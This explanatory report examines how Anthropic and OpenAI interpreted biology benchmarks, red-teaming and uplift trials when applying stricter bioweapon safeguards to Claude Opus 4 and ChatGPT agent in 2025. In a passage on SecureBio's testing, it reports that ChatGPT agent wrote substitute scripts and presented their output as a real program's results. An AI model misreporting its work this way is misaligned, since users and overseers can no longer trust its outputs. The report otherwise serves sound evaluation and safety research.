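# How AI developers weigh conflicting biology benchmarks and trials when deciding on safeguards

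## What has to be decided, and the evidence available

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a good deal of biology from the papers, textbooks and online discussions in their training data. This knowledge helps scientists, but it might also help someone without the necessary training make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models have therefore published policies that define a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards than usual. Before each major release, the developer has to judge whether the new model crosses that threshold and choose its safeguards accordingly.

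Developers can do harm by adding safeguards a model doesn't need or by leaving out ones it does. These safeguards are mainly filters that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous help, and security measures against theft of the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, conceded in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that such filters add computing costs and will inevitably block some legitimate questions. Leaving them off a model that is dangerous enough to need them could do far more harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

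### Two thresholds for novices

The threshold that mattered most at Anthropic in 2025 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model that crosses the threshold requires the deployment and security safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

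OpenAI calls its equivalent level High. A model reaches this level if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this assistance with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The two companies clearly have the same sort of person in mind, but their wordings differ in places. OpenAI set its baseline at a date before capable chatbots existed, so a new model could count as High even if it added nothing to what last year's chatbots already offered. Anthropic's text specifies no baseline, though its experiments compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating a threat, while Anthropic's policy also includes deployment. However, a footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 report gives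 the threshold as "obtaining, producing, or deploying", and the "or" sets a lower bar than "and" would.

Neither company put a number on "significantly" or "meaningful", so no test score settles the matter by itself. Someone has to judge from the score how much the model would help a person with a science degree who intends harm.

### The kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model completes alone. Developers often compare this score with that of human experts. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

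Two benchmarks come up often in these decisions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests whether a model can troubleshoot difficult virology experiments, often from images, using practical knowledge that is hard to find online. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad multiple-choice test of whether a model would make a useful biology research assistant, with questions on reading figures, handling sequences and correcting protocols.

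Ho and Berg think the virology test is much more informative about risk than LAB-Bench. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can find artificial errors planted in published protocols, but anyone who wanted the correct protocol could look it up. Neither benchmark involves a laboratory or a novice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in their own vocabulary, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The advantage of benchmarks is speed. A developer can run them on every new model, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in February 2026 that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

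*Agentic tasks* are benchmarks in which the model uses software tools to produce something, such as working code or a design file, which a program then checks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), one such benchmark, sets out design rules that include access to relevant tools, automatic scoring and precisely specified human baselines. Without a human score, nobody can tell how much a model adds to what people could already do. These tasks show that a model can carry out a piece of computational work, but they don't test any work done away from the computer.

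In *expert red-teaming*, specialists question a model at length to see whether it will give dangerous help, then report their judgment. Unlike a fixed question set, they can follow up a suspicious answer. But there is no control group, so they can show that a model gives out worrying information but not whether the internet would have served just as well. Outsiders also find the results hard to weigh because, as Ho and Berg complain, companies often don't even disclose who did the questioning. OpenAI's framework classes red-teaming as a "deep dive", a slower check on the automated scores.

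An *uplift trial* measures how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Some participants get the model and others don't. The cheaper kind of trial tests only written work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a *helpful-only* Claude, a version without its usual refusals. Biodefence experts then graded the plans. Anthropic calls such trials an imperfect proxy because they leave out materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

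*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) offers the best check so far on how well a benchmark can stand in for a trial of this sort. Novices answered benchmark questions, some with several leading models and some with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and expert virologists 22.2%, though the experts had no AI help and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's benchmark score can overstate what a beginner will achieve with it, even on the same questions.

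The last kind of evidence is the *wet-lab trial*, in which participants do physical laboratory work. These trials come closest to what the thresholds describe, but they are slow. By METR's account, the largest public example, an eight-week trial with 153 novices, took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was going on. People disagree about whether money is the obstacle. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes uplift studies as too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests on models. METR put the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and said the obstacle was a shortage of people able to run trials. Those figures suggest that time is more of a constraint than money.

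Laboratory trials can also mislead. Ho and Berg point out that a trial will overstate the danger if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. Because study designs differ so much, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

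### The first trials, and what a null result means

The early trials tested written work and found no statistically significant benefit from AI models. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. The main comparison was between four teams with only the internet and eight that also had one of two models from the summer of 2023. Expert judges scored the plans for viability on a nine-point scale. Plans from the teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64), and no plan came close to workable. The same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a study of 50 biologists with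 PhDs and 50 students, in which half of each group had GPT-4. In sessions of up to five hours, they answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. Participants with GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A *null result* means only that a trial found no statistically significant difference, so these results don't show that the models were harmless. A small trial will usually find no significant difference unless the effect is huge. It is more useful to ask how large an effect the data still allow. RAND's published figures imply a 95% interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. That excludes a jump to a workable plan, which would have needed a score of about 7, but not a modest improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that its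 own study could detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues calculated that even the 153-person laboratory trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The choice of statistical test also affects whether a result counts as significant. OpenAI applied a correction that raises the bar for significance when researchers make many comparisons at once, and admitted in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without it. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that critics had seized on this, and added more generally that the same differences in score could have reached significance in either study with more participants. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but OpenAI itself observed that missing a danger may be a much worse error when a test is meant to give warning.

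A larger sample would not fix some causes of null results. One of RAND's two models refused so many questions that its users went back to Google, so the trial partly measured 2023 refusals rather than the model's knowledge. (OpenAI gave a version without refusals to its experts but not to its students, which makes the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 hard to interpret.) Mouton and colleagues also conceded that their participants might have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, which could produce a null result whether or not the threat was real. Team composition seemed to matter more than access to a model. Tasks can also be so easy that a model has little room to help. In a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024, Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

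### Ruling out and ruling in

Before 2025 the weakness of the trials did not matter much, because developers could rely on the fact that models did worse than experts on the benchmarks. A model that cannot answer a virologist's practical questions is unlikely to be much use to a novice with the same questions, so a low score was good evidence that the risk was low. This is *rule-out* evidence, meaning it is enough to show that a model is below a threshold.

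Ho and Berg write that poor performance on these benchmarks is a good sign, while good performance is "highly ambiguous". Nearly every model that could help a novice build a weapon would score well, so a low score should greatly reduce concern that a model is dangerous. But many models that could not help would also score well, because the novice also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and patience. A high score should therefore raise concern only a little. *Rule-in* evidence, which is enough to show that a model is above the threshold, has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are the trials, which are slow and noisy.

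A low score is informative only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways of working with the same model. Its framework still treats low and high scores differently. If a model stays below the preset marks on the automated tests, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has not reached the High threshold. If the model passes those marks, the group can find that it has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, but neither outcome is automatic. The group is supposed to judge on the totality of the evidence.

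By early 2025, models no longer scored low. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and within a year Claude went from below the expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test to well above it. By the middle of 2026, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), leading models were scoring about 52% on the test, compared with 22% for experts. The paper calls the test unsaturated because scores are still well below 100%. For ruling out risk, however, the relevant threshold is the expert score, and a benchmark is *saturated* in that sense once models have passed the level that was meant to signal concern. A benchmark saturated in this way may still rank models against one another, but it no longer gives anyone a reason to think a model is safe.

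Informed people then assessed the same generation of models quite differently. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND a year after the null result, argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Ho and Berg thought the published tests made this plausible but were not strong evidence for it. For them, plausibility was enough to largely justify Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. Anthropic's policy allowed this. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company may apply a higher standard than it is sure a model requires, and may remove the protections later if the model proves to be below the threshold.

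## Anthropic, May 2025: Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards and kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the baseline for all its earlier models. In the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described this as the first real test of Anthropic's policy.

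Anthropic published enough for outsiders to follow most of its reasoning. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two models gives a threshold and a result for nearly every biology test. One test was a trial with human participants, which was rare at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

In the card, Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the CBRN threshold.

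### A commitment made before the results

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2. It judged the model to be far enough below the threshold but warned of a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". After the launch, the company decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice at running them.

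So the test results didn't determine whether Opus 4 would launch with ASL-3 safeguards, but they were relevant to whether it needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards and whether Sonnet 4 could do without ASL-3.

Anthropic described its early use of ASL-3 as erring on the side of caution, which its policy permits, but the policy would have required ASL-3 anyway once the results were in. To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, even allowing for improvements that outsiders might make with widely available techniques. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated "a substantial period during which models are not demonstrably close" to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

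Only the early preparation was voluntary. If Anthropic had not had the safeguards ready by May, its policy would have required it either to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance or not to release the model.

### The test results

Most of Anthropic's biology tests were rule-out tests. The company ran them on several versions of each model from different stages of training, including helpful-only versions, and included every version's scores in the report for its decision-makers. The consultancy Deloitte supplied biosecurity specialists for several of the tests. The table gives the published results for the ASL-3 threshold.

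| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-plan trial | Uplift of 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× (63% against 25% for the control group) | 1.70× (42% against 25%) | 1.53× after re-marking |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 | Below Sonnet 4 |
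| Long-form virology, task 2 | As for task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 | Below Sonnet 4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above experts | Above experts | Above experts |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than or equal to experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Nearing human level | Below Sonnet 4 on three parts |
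| DNA-order screening test | Whole task completed for at least one pathogen | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |
| Deloitte red-teaming | No fixed line; written judgment | Substantially more risk in certain parts of the process | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm | Critical errors that would prevent success |

These results are mixed. On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 scored well below the threshold and no better than its predecessors. But experts marked the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. For instance, Sonnet 3.7 had 17 correct answers in its own February system card and 18 in the May card. On the DNA-order test, models passed some steps, but none completed the task.

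Anthropic could no longer use either public benchmark to rule out risk. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so Anthropic counted that test as saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored only 43.8%, but Anthropic was using the test only to rule out risk. Opus 4 was still substantially below human level on the figure-reading part of LAB-Bench, so it hadn't strictly met the threshold, but Anthropic had already stopped treating that benchmark as a valid rule-out test in February.

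Opus 4's most worrying scores came from the long-form virology tasks. These agentic tasks, which SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science helped to develop, require a model to complete a long series of design and planning steps. Anthropic had decided to treat scores below 0.50 as safe on this measure, scores above 0.80 as evidence of ASL-3 capability, and scores in between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task.

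Anthropic nevertheless did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and wrote only that the scores increased its concern. There are decent reasons for holding back. The model scored 0.72 on the other task, and it improved on earlier models mainly in computational design rather than laboratory protocols. Anthropic also writes that rule-in evidence typically involves human trials. Still, the company had set a rule-in line, the model passed it on one of the two tasks, and Anthropic doesn't explain in the card why that was not enough.

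The scoring may also have overstated the models' abilities. Both virology tasks counted a model's best results across five attempts. For a different test, of creative biology, Anthropic argued that average scores were more realistic because an attacker couldn't tell which of many answers was correct. The same argument might apply to the virology tasks. Counting a model's best efforts makes sense for a rule-out test, but a high score obtained that way is weaker evidence that a novice could get the same result.

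Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, although both new models made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, but this is hard to weigh without knowing what they saw.

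### Below the line, but too close to it

Of the evidence in the system card, the written-plan trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly, and its result is the oddest part of the decision. Anthropic wanted to measure how much Claude helped compared with the tools available in 2023. Participants spent up to two days writing a plan, either with or without a helpful-only Claude, in groups of 8 to 10 people. Sepal AI and Mercor recruited the participants, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme.

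The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the second score by the first to get an uplift of 2.53×. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk at an acceptable level. Opus 4 was below that threshold, but Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

This makes sense if the measurement was imprecise, as it must have been with so few people. The card gives each average with a margin, 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%, but doesn't define the margin or give one for the ratio. The intervals below are this report's own rough calculation, which assumes nine people in each group. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the model group's average *m* and the control group's average *c*, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √((*s*₁/*m*)² + (*s*₂/*c*)²).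 Adding and subtracting 1.96 times this figure on the logarithmic scale gives an approximate 95% interval.

| If "±" means | Opus 4 (2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8× to 3.6× | 1.2× to 2.5× |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.95× to 3.0× |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8× to 7.6× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

Every interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8×. The widest is hard to believe, because a standard error of 13 points would imply a spread of about 39 points between individuals. On a scale that stops at 100%, that would require almost everyone to have scored near zero or near full marks. Even the narrowest interval, with no other information about the model, would leave roughly a 30% chance that the true ratio was above 2.8×.

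Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because the ratio divides by its small average. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8×. With nine people in the group, one person scoring about 22 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

Anthropic was therefore justified in saying that the trial couldn't rule out the threshold. However, this means that the threshold it applied in practice was well below 2.8×. On the narrowest reading of the margin, a trial of this size can rule out 2.8× only if the measured uplift is about 1.9× or less.

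In February, Anthropic had measured Sonnet 3.7's uplift at about 2.1× and accepted this as below the threshold. By the reasoning it used in May, that result would probably have been too close to the threshold as well, though the sizes of the February groups would affect the calculation. Outside participants in the February trial averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic's own staff averaged 27% and 57%. The margins of error for the groups using the model were about 20 points.

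### What the 2.8× and 5× lines measure

Ho and Berg objected to the thresholds. They couldn't tell where the numbers came from, and the marking scheme was not public. The upper threshold, for "significant additional risk", also looked impossible to reach. It was five times the control score of 25%, or 125%, and if marks stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4×. Ho and Berg allowed that the scale might go above 100%, but the card doesn't give its range.

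Anthropic offered an alternative form of the upper line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which doesn't help much. Ho and Berg considered it most natural to read this as the difference between the two scores. A gain of 80 points on a control score of 25% would require 105%, which is also impossible on a scale that stops at 100%. They suggested another formula under which the two forms agree: the difference divided by the model group's score. This comes to 0.8 exactly when the model group scores five times as much as the control group, so it leads back to 125%. (Opus 4 would score 0.60 on this measure.)

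The February system card suggests a third possibility. Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capability. If "raw uplift" loosely meant that average, the threshold would be a reachable 3.2 times the control score, and Opus 4's 63% would fall short of it. The May card doesn't confirm this reading.

The same February document gives a clue to how the problem arose. In it, Anthropic derived the 2.8× and 5× figures from an analysis of a "real-world" uplift trial, then applied similar figures to written plans. A real-world trial naturally measures the chance of success, which could rise from 1% to 5%, making an attack five times as likely to work. But scores for written plans are not chances of success. A plan that scores 63% isn't two and a half times as likely to work as one that scores 25%, particularly as every participant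 in the May trial made at least one critical error. If a single critical error makes a plan fail, none of the plans would have worked, and the ratio of success rates would be undefined.

Anthropic described its use of the same figures for written plans as conservative. A model may do little to remove the practical obstacles that a written trial leaves out, so uplift on paper could well exceed uplift in practice. But the maximum score has the opposite effect, because a control group that already scores 25% limits how large the ratio can get. It isn't clear which effect is bigger. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

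The uplift measured for Sonnet 3.7 also dropped from about 2.1× to 1.53× when Deloitte updated its marking scheme. That drop is twice the gap between Opus 4's score and the 2.8× line. If the old scheme had raised Opus 4's result by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5×. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the new scheme may be the better one, but it's hard to attach much meaning to whether a model scores above or below 2.8×.

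The trial is more convincing as a comparison between models. Under the same marking scheme, participants scored much higher with Opus 4 than with Sonnet 4, and higher with either than with the internet alone. In September 2025, Anthropic added that participants using Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer critical errors than the control group, and it contrasted this with RAND's earlier null result.

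### What Anthropic was willing to rule out

Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the decision in which the tests mattered most, based on comparisons with other models. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70×, close to the 1.53× of a model Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7.

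The automated tests hadn't ruled Sonnet 4 out by Anthropic's own thresholds. It scored above the virology experts, and on both long-form virology tasks it was in the middle zone that called for more testing. Anthropic noted that it was below the rule-in threshold, which is a weaker claim than being below the rule-out threshold. Sonnet 3.7 had also been in the middle zone in February, with 69.7% on an earlier version of the evaluation. The argument for Sonnet 4 therefore depended on the trial and the red-teaming, and the trial was flawed because it used an earlier snapshot of the model that was, in Anthropic's words, "likely less capable". The company planned further testing but didn't expect it to change the outcome.

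If a developer treats each new model as safe because it resembles the last one, a series of small improvements can carry a model across a threshold without any single step looking alarming. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" when discussing its creative biology test, and declined to treat a similar score as strong evidence. The worry also applies to Sonnet 4, though less strongly, because Anthropic compared it with Sonnet 3.7 on several tests rather than one.

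The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 safeguards. The corresponding threshold concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Here Anthropic was confident, calling Opus 4 "substantially below" the level of concern, although some of the evidence was thin:

- On creative biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7. There was no agreed passing score, and Anthropic treated the similarity as weak evidence.
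- On a set of six computational biology tasks, all the models were clearly below the rule-out line on four. On the other two, a substantial number of outputs exceeded the lower bound, partly because the models could find or remember published answers.
- One expert questioned the models for two days and found that Opus 4 could help in at least one place, but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

The ASL-4 threshold, which concerns state programmes, is much higher than the ASL-3 threshold for novices, so weaker tests may be enough to show that a model is below it. Even so, Anthropic accepted mixed results as reassuring for ASL-4 when similar results would probably not have reassured it about ASL-3. This was mainly because it believed, before looking at any one score, that the model was further from the ASL-4 threshold.

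### The laboratory pilot

Anthropic's only evidence from laboratory work was the eight-person pilot of 2024, which found no uplift. The pilot used an older version of Claude and isn't among the tests listed in the May system card for Opus 4, so it had little direct bearing on the release. But Anthropic's interpretation of the pilot, in its September 2025 account of biological risk, helps show how the company weighs such results.

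Anthropic concluded that the pilot's null result was not strong evidence for or against AI uplift. It drew attention to how well all the participants had done, including the group without Claude. Many experts regard *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people can't easily put into words, as the main barrier to making a biological weapon. Anthropic reasoned that if novices could manage laboratory tasks with only the internet, this barrier might be lower than many had suggested.

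The first conclusion is clearly right, given how small the pilot was and how little room its tasks left for improvement. The second is less well supported. The protocols were "fairly basic", as Anthropic said, and success with them is weak evidence about the harder work that a weapon would require. It's also unclear whether the finding supports stronger or weaker safeguards. If laboratory skill is less of an obstacle, a good written plan is more dangerous, and the written-plan trial deserves more weight. But if novices can already do the work without AI, a model adds less to what they can do, and the threshold depends on how much the model adds.

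Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and did not try to settle the question with the eight-person study.

### What ASL-3 added, and who approved it

The most visible new safeguards were real-time *classifiers*, separate language models that check both what users write and what Claude answers. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring after the fact to look for misuse that the classifiers miss. It paid outside researchers to report weaknesses, and exempted some vetted organisations from the classifiers where their legitimate work required it.

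These measures target sustained help over weeks or months rather than single facts that anyone can look up. Without them, Opus 4 gave harmful answers slightly more often than Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's ordinary refusal tests, partly because of its greater ability in biology. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated the biology prompts.

The security measures consisted of more than 100 controls against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to run a copy without safeguards. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the large weight files unnoticed. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the ASL-3 standard had anticipated.

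The security standard doesn't cover theft by attackers working for states that specifically target the company. On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic widened the exclusions. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it narrowed the standard shortly before the company first had to meet it.

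The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. An internal team, the Frontier Red Team, tested the models and wrote a report on their capabilities, which another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised. Outside experts advised on the final results, though the policy did not give them a veto. The British and American government AI institutes did their own testing before release. The policy required the two decision-makers to share their conclusion with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors, before going ahead.

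### What would have reversed the decision

Anthropic would remove the protections only if further evaluation showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It gave no date for finishing that evaluation, and said that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. In September the classifiers were still on, and only Opus 4 and its direct successor, Opus 4.1, had them.

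Benchmarks that were already saturated were unlikely to provide the necessary evidence, and Anthropic could not point to real attacks. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the possibility that AI could help individuals make and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and said that nobody could put a reliable number on the risk.

A larger written-plan trial could have narrowed the uncertainty. If the margin is a standard deviation, then by the same rough calculation as before, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people in each group, instead of the 8 to 10 it used, to show that an uplift of 2.53× was really below 2.8×. A trial of that size would still have measured scores on written plans, so Anthropic would also have needed a better reason to believe that 2.8× was the right threshold.

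## OpenAI, July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High capability in biology

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites, run code and work through long research tasks. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

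For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI relied on benchmarks, outside testers, the opinions of seven experts and an argument about how small improvements add up. It published no measurement of how much the agent helped people with a written task. Anthropic had measured this for its unrestricted model, although the result was hard to interpret.

### The months before the launch

OpenAI's public position shifted quickly in 2025. In its April update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. It also wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science", which would soon create such risks. That remark was about scientific ability in general and didn't mention novices. In the July system card, OpenAI wrote that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of the High threshold.

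On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that the company expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had told the news site Axios the same thing. OpenAI still placed o3, a reasoning model in the same family as ChatGPT agent, below the threshold.

In the June notice, OpenAI said it would not wait for proof because its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It was investing in wet-lab uplift studies, in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks, but was putting safeguards in place in the meantime. Early versions were already running on o3 and other models. With many of the safeguards working by July, treating a new product as High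 was probably much easier for OpenAI than starting from nothing.

### The automated tests

ChatGPT agent combines two earlier OpenAI products: deep research, which writes reports from many online sources, and Operator, which controls a web browser. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a helpful-only version where relevant.

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None published | Above 20% on every stage |
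| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Average of 40% | Above the baseline, but no higher than earlier models |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, but the highest of any model |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

A "consensus" baseline is roughly the score a group of experts would get by giving its most common answer to each question. It is usually harder to beat than the score of a typical expert working alone.

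These scores don't clearly separate ChatGPT agent from models that OpenAI had placed below the threshold. On virology, even GPT-4o, which was more than a year old, beat the human average of 40%. That average is well above the 22% that experts score on the Virology Capabilities Test, probably because OpenAI used an easier format. OpenAI's later version of the test gives credit only if the model picks every true statement and no false ones. On tacit knowledge, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the consensus. A score above 20% on the long-form questions means little without a human score to compare it with.

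ChatGPT agent set a record on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench with errors planted in protocols. OpenAI had made the test harder by removing the multiple-choice answers. It had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, one point above the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI then did more to remove contamination, where a model gets credit for an answer it could have found online, and this lowered o3's score to below the median.

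Contamination complicates testing a browsing agent because looking up an answer doesn't show OpenAI whether the model can solve the problem. But a novice who needs a working protocol wouldn't care how the model found it. None of these four tests measures what matters for the threshold, which is whether the novice could have found the same answer with an ordinary search.

### SecureBio and the seven experts

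The clearest evidence of improvement came from outside testers. Eight people from SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that involved finding and combining many sources.

SecureBio's most striking result came from World-Class Biology, a set of very hard questions written by experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

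OpenAI describes this as significantly better, but ten questions are very few. With o3's average 15% chance on each question, ChatGPT agent would still have got four or more right about one time in twenty. Choosing questions that o3 usually fails also biases the comparison against o3, because another model of equal ability would fail a somewhat different set. However, SecureBio had predicted that the agent would do better on tasks of this kind, and its experience on other tasks supported that prediction, so the improvement was probably real.

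Its other results were mixed:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent answered the ten control questions correctly and failed all 15 hard ones, much like o3.
- On two unpublished benchmarks it did worse than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search.
- It got a perfect score on a DNA design task in nearly every run.
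- When it couldn't run a specialised biology program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's real results.

Two of SecureBio's virologists also spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could handle several related requests at once, while earlier models needed each request made separately. They thought this offered a clearer path to harm.

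OpenAI's threshold depends on how much the model would help a novice, and its own experts came closest to assessing that. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version, then completed a survey about its abilities and how much it would help different kinds of user. On average, they rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They judged its knowledge to be close to a subject expert's but found it less reliable at tasks that required tools.

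The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, mainly for graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice.

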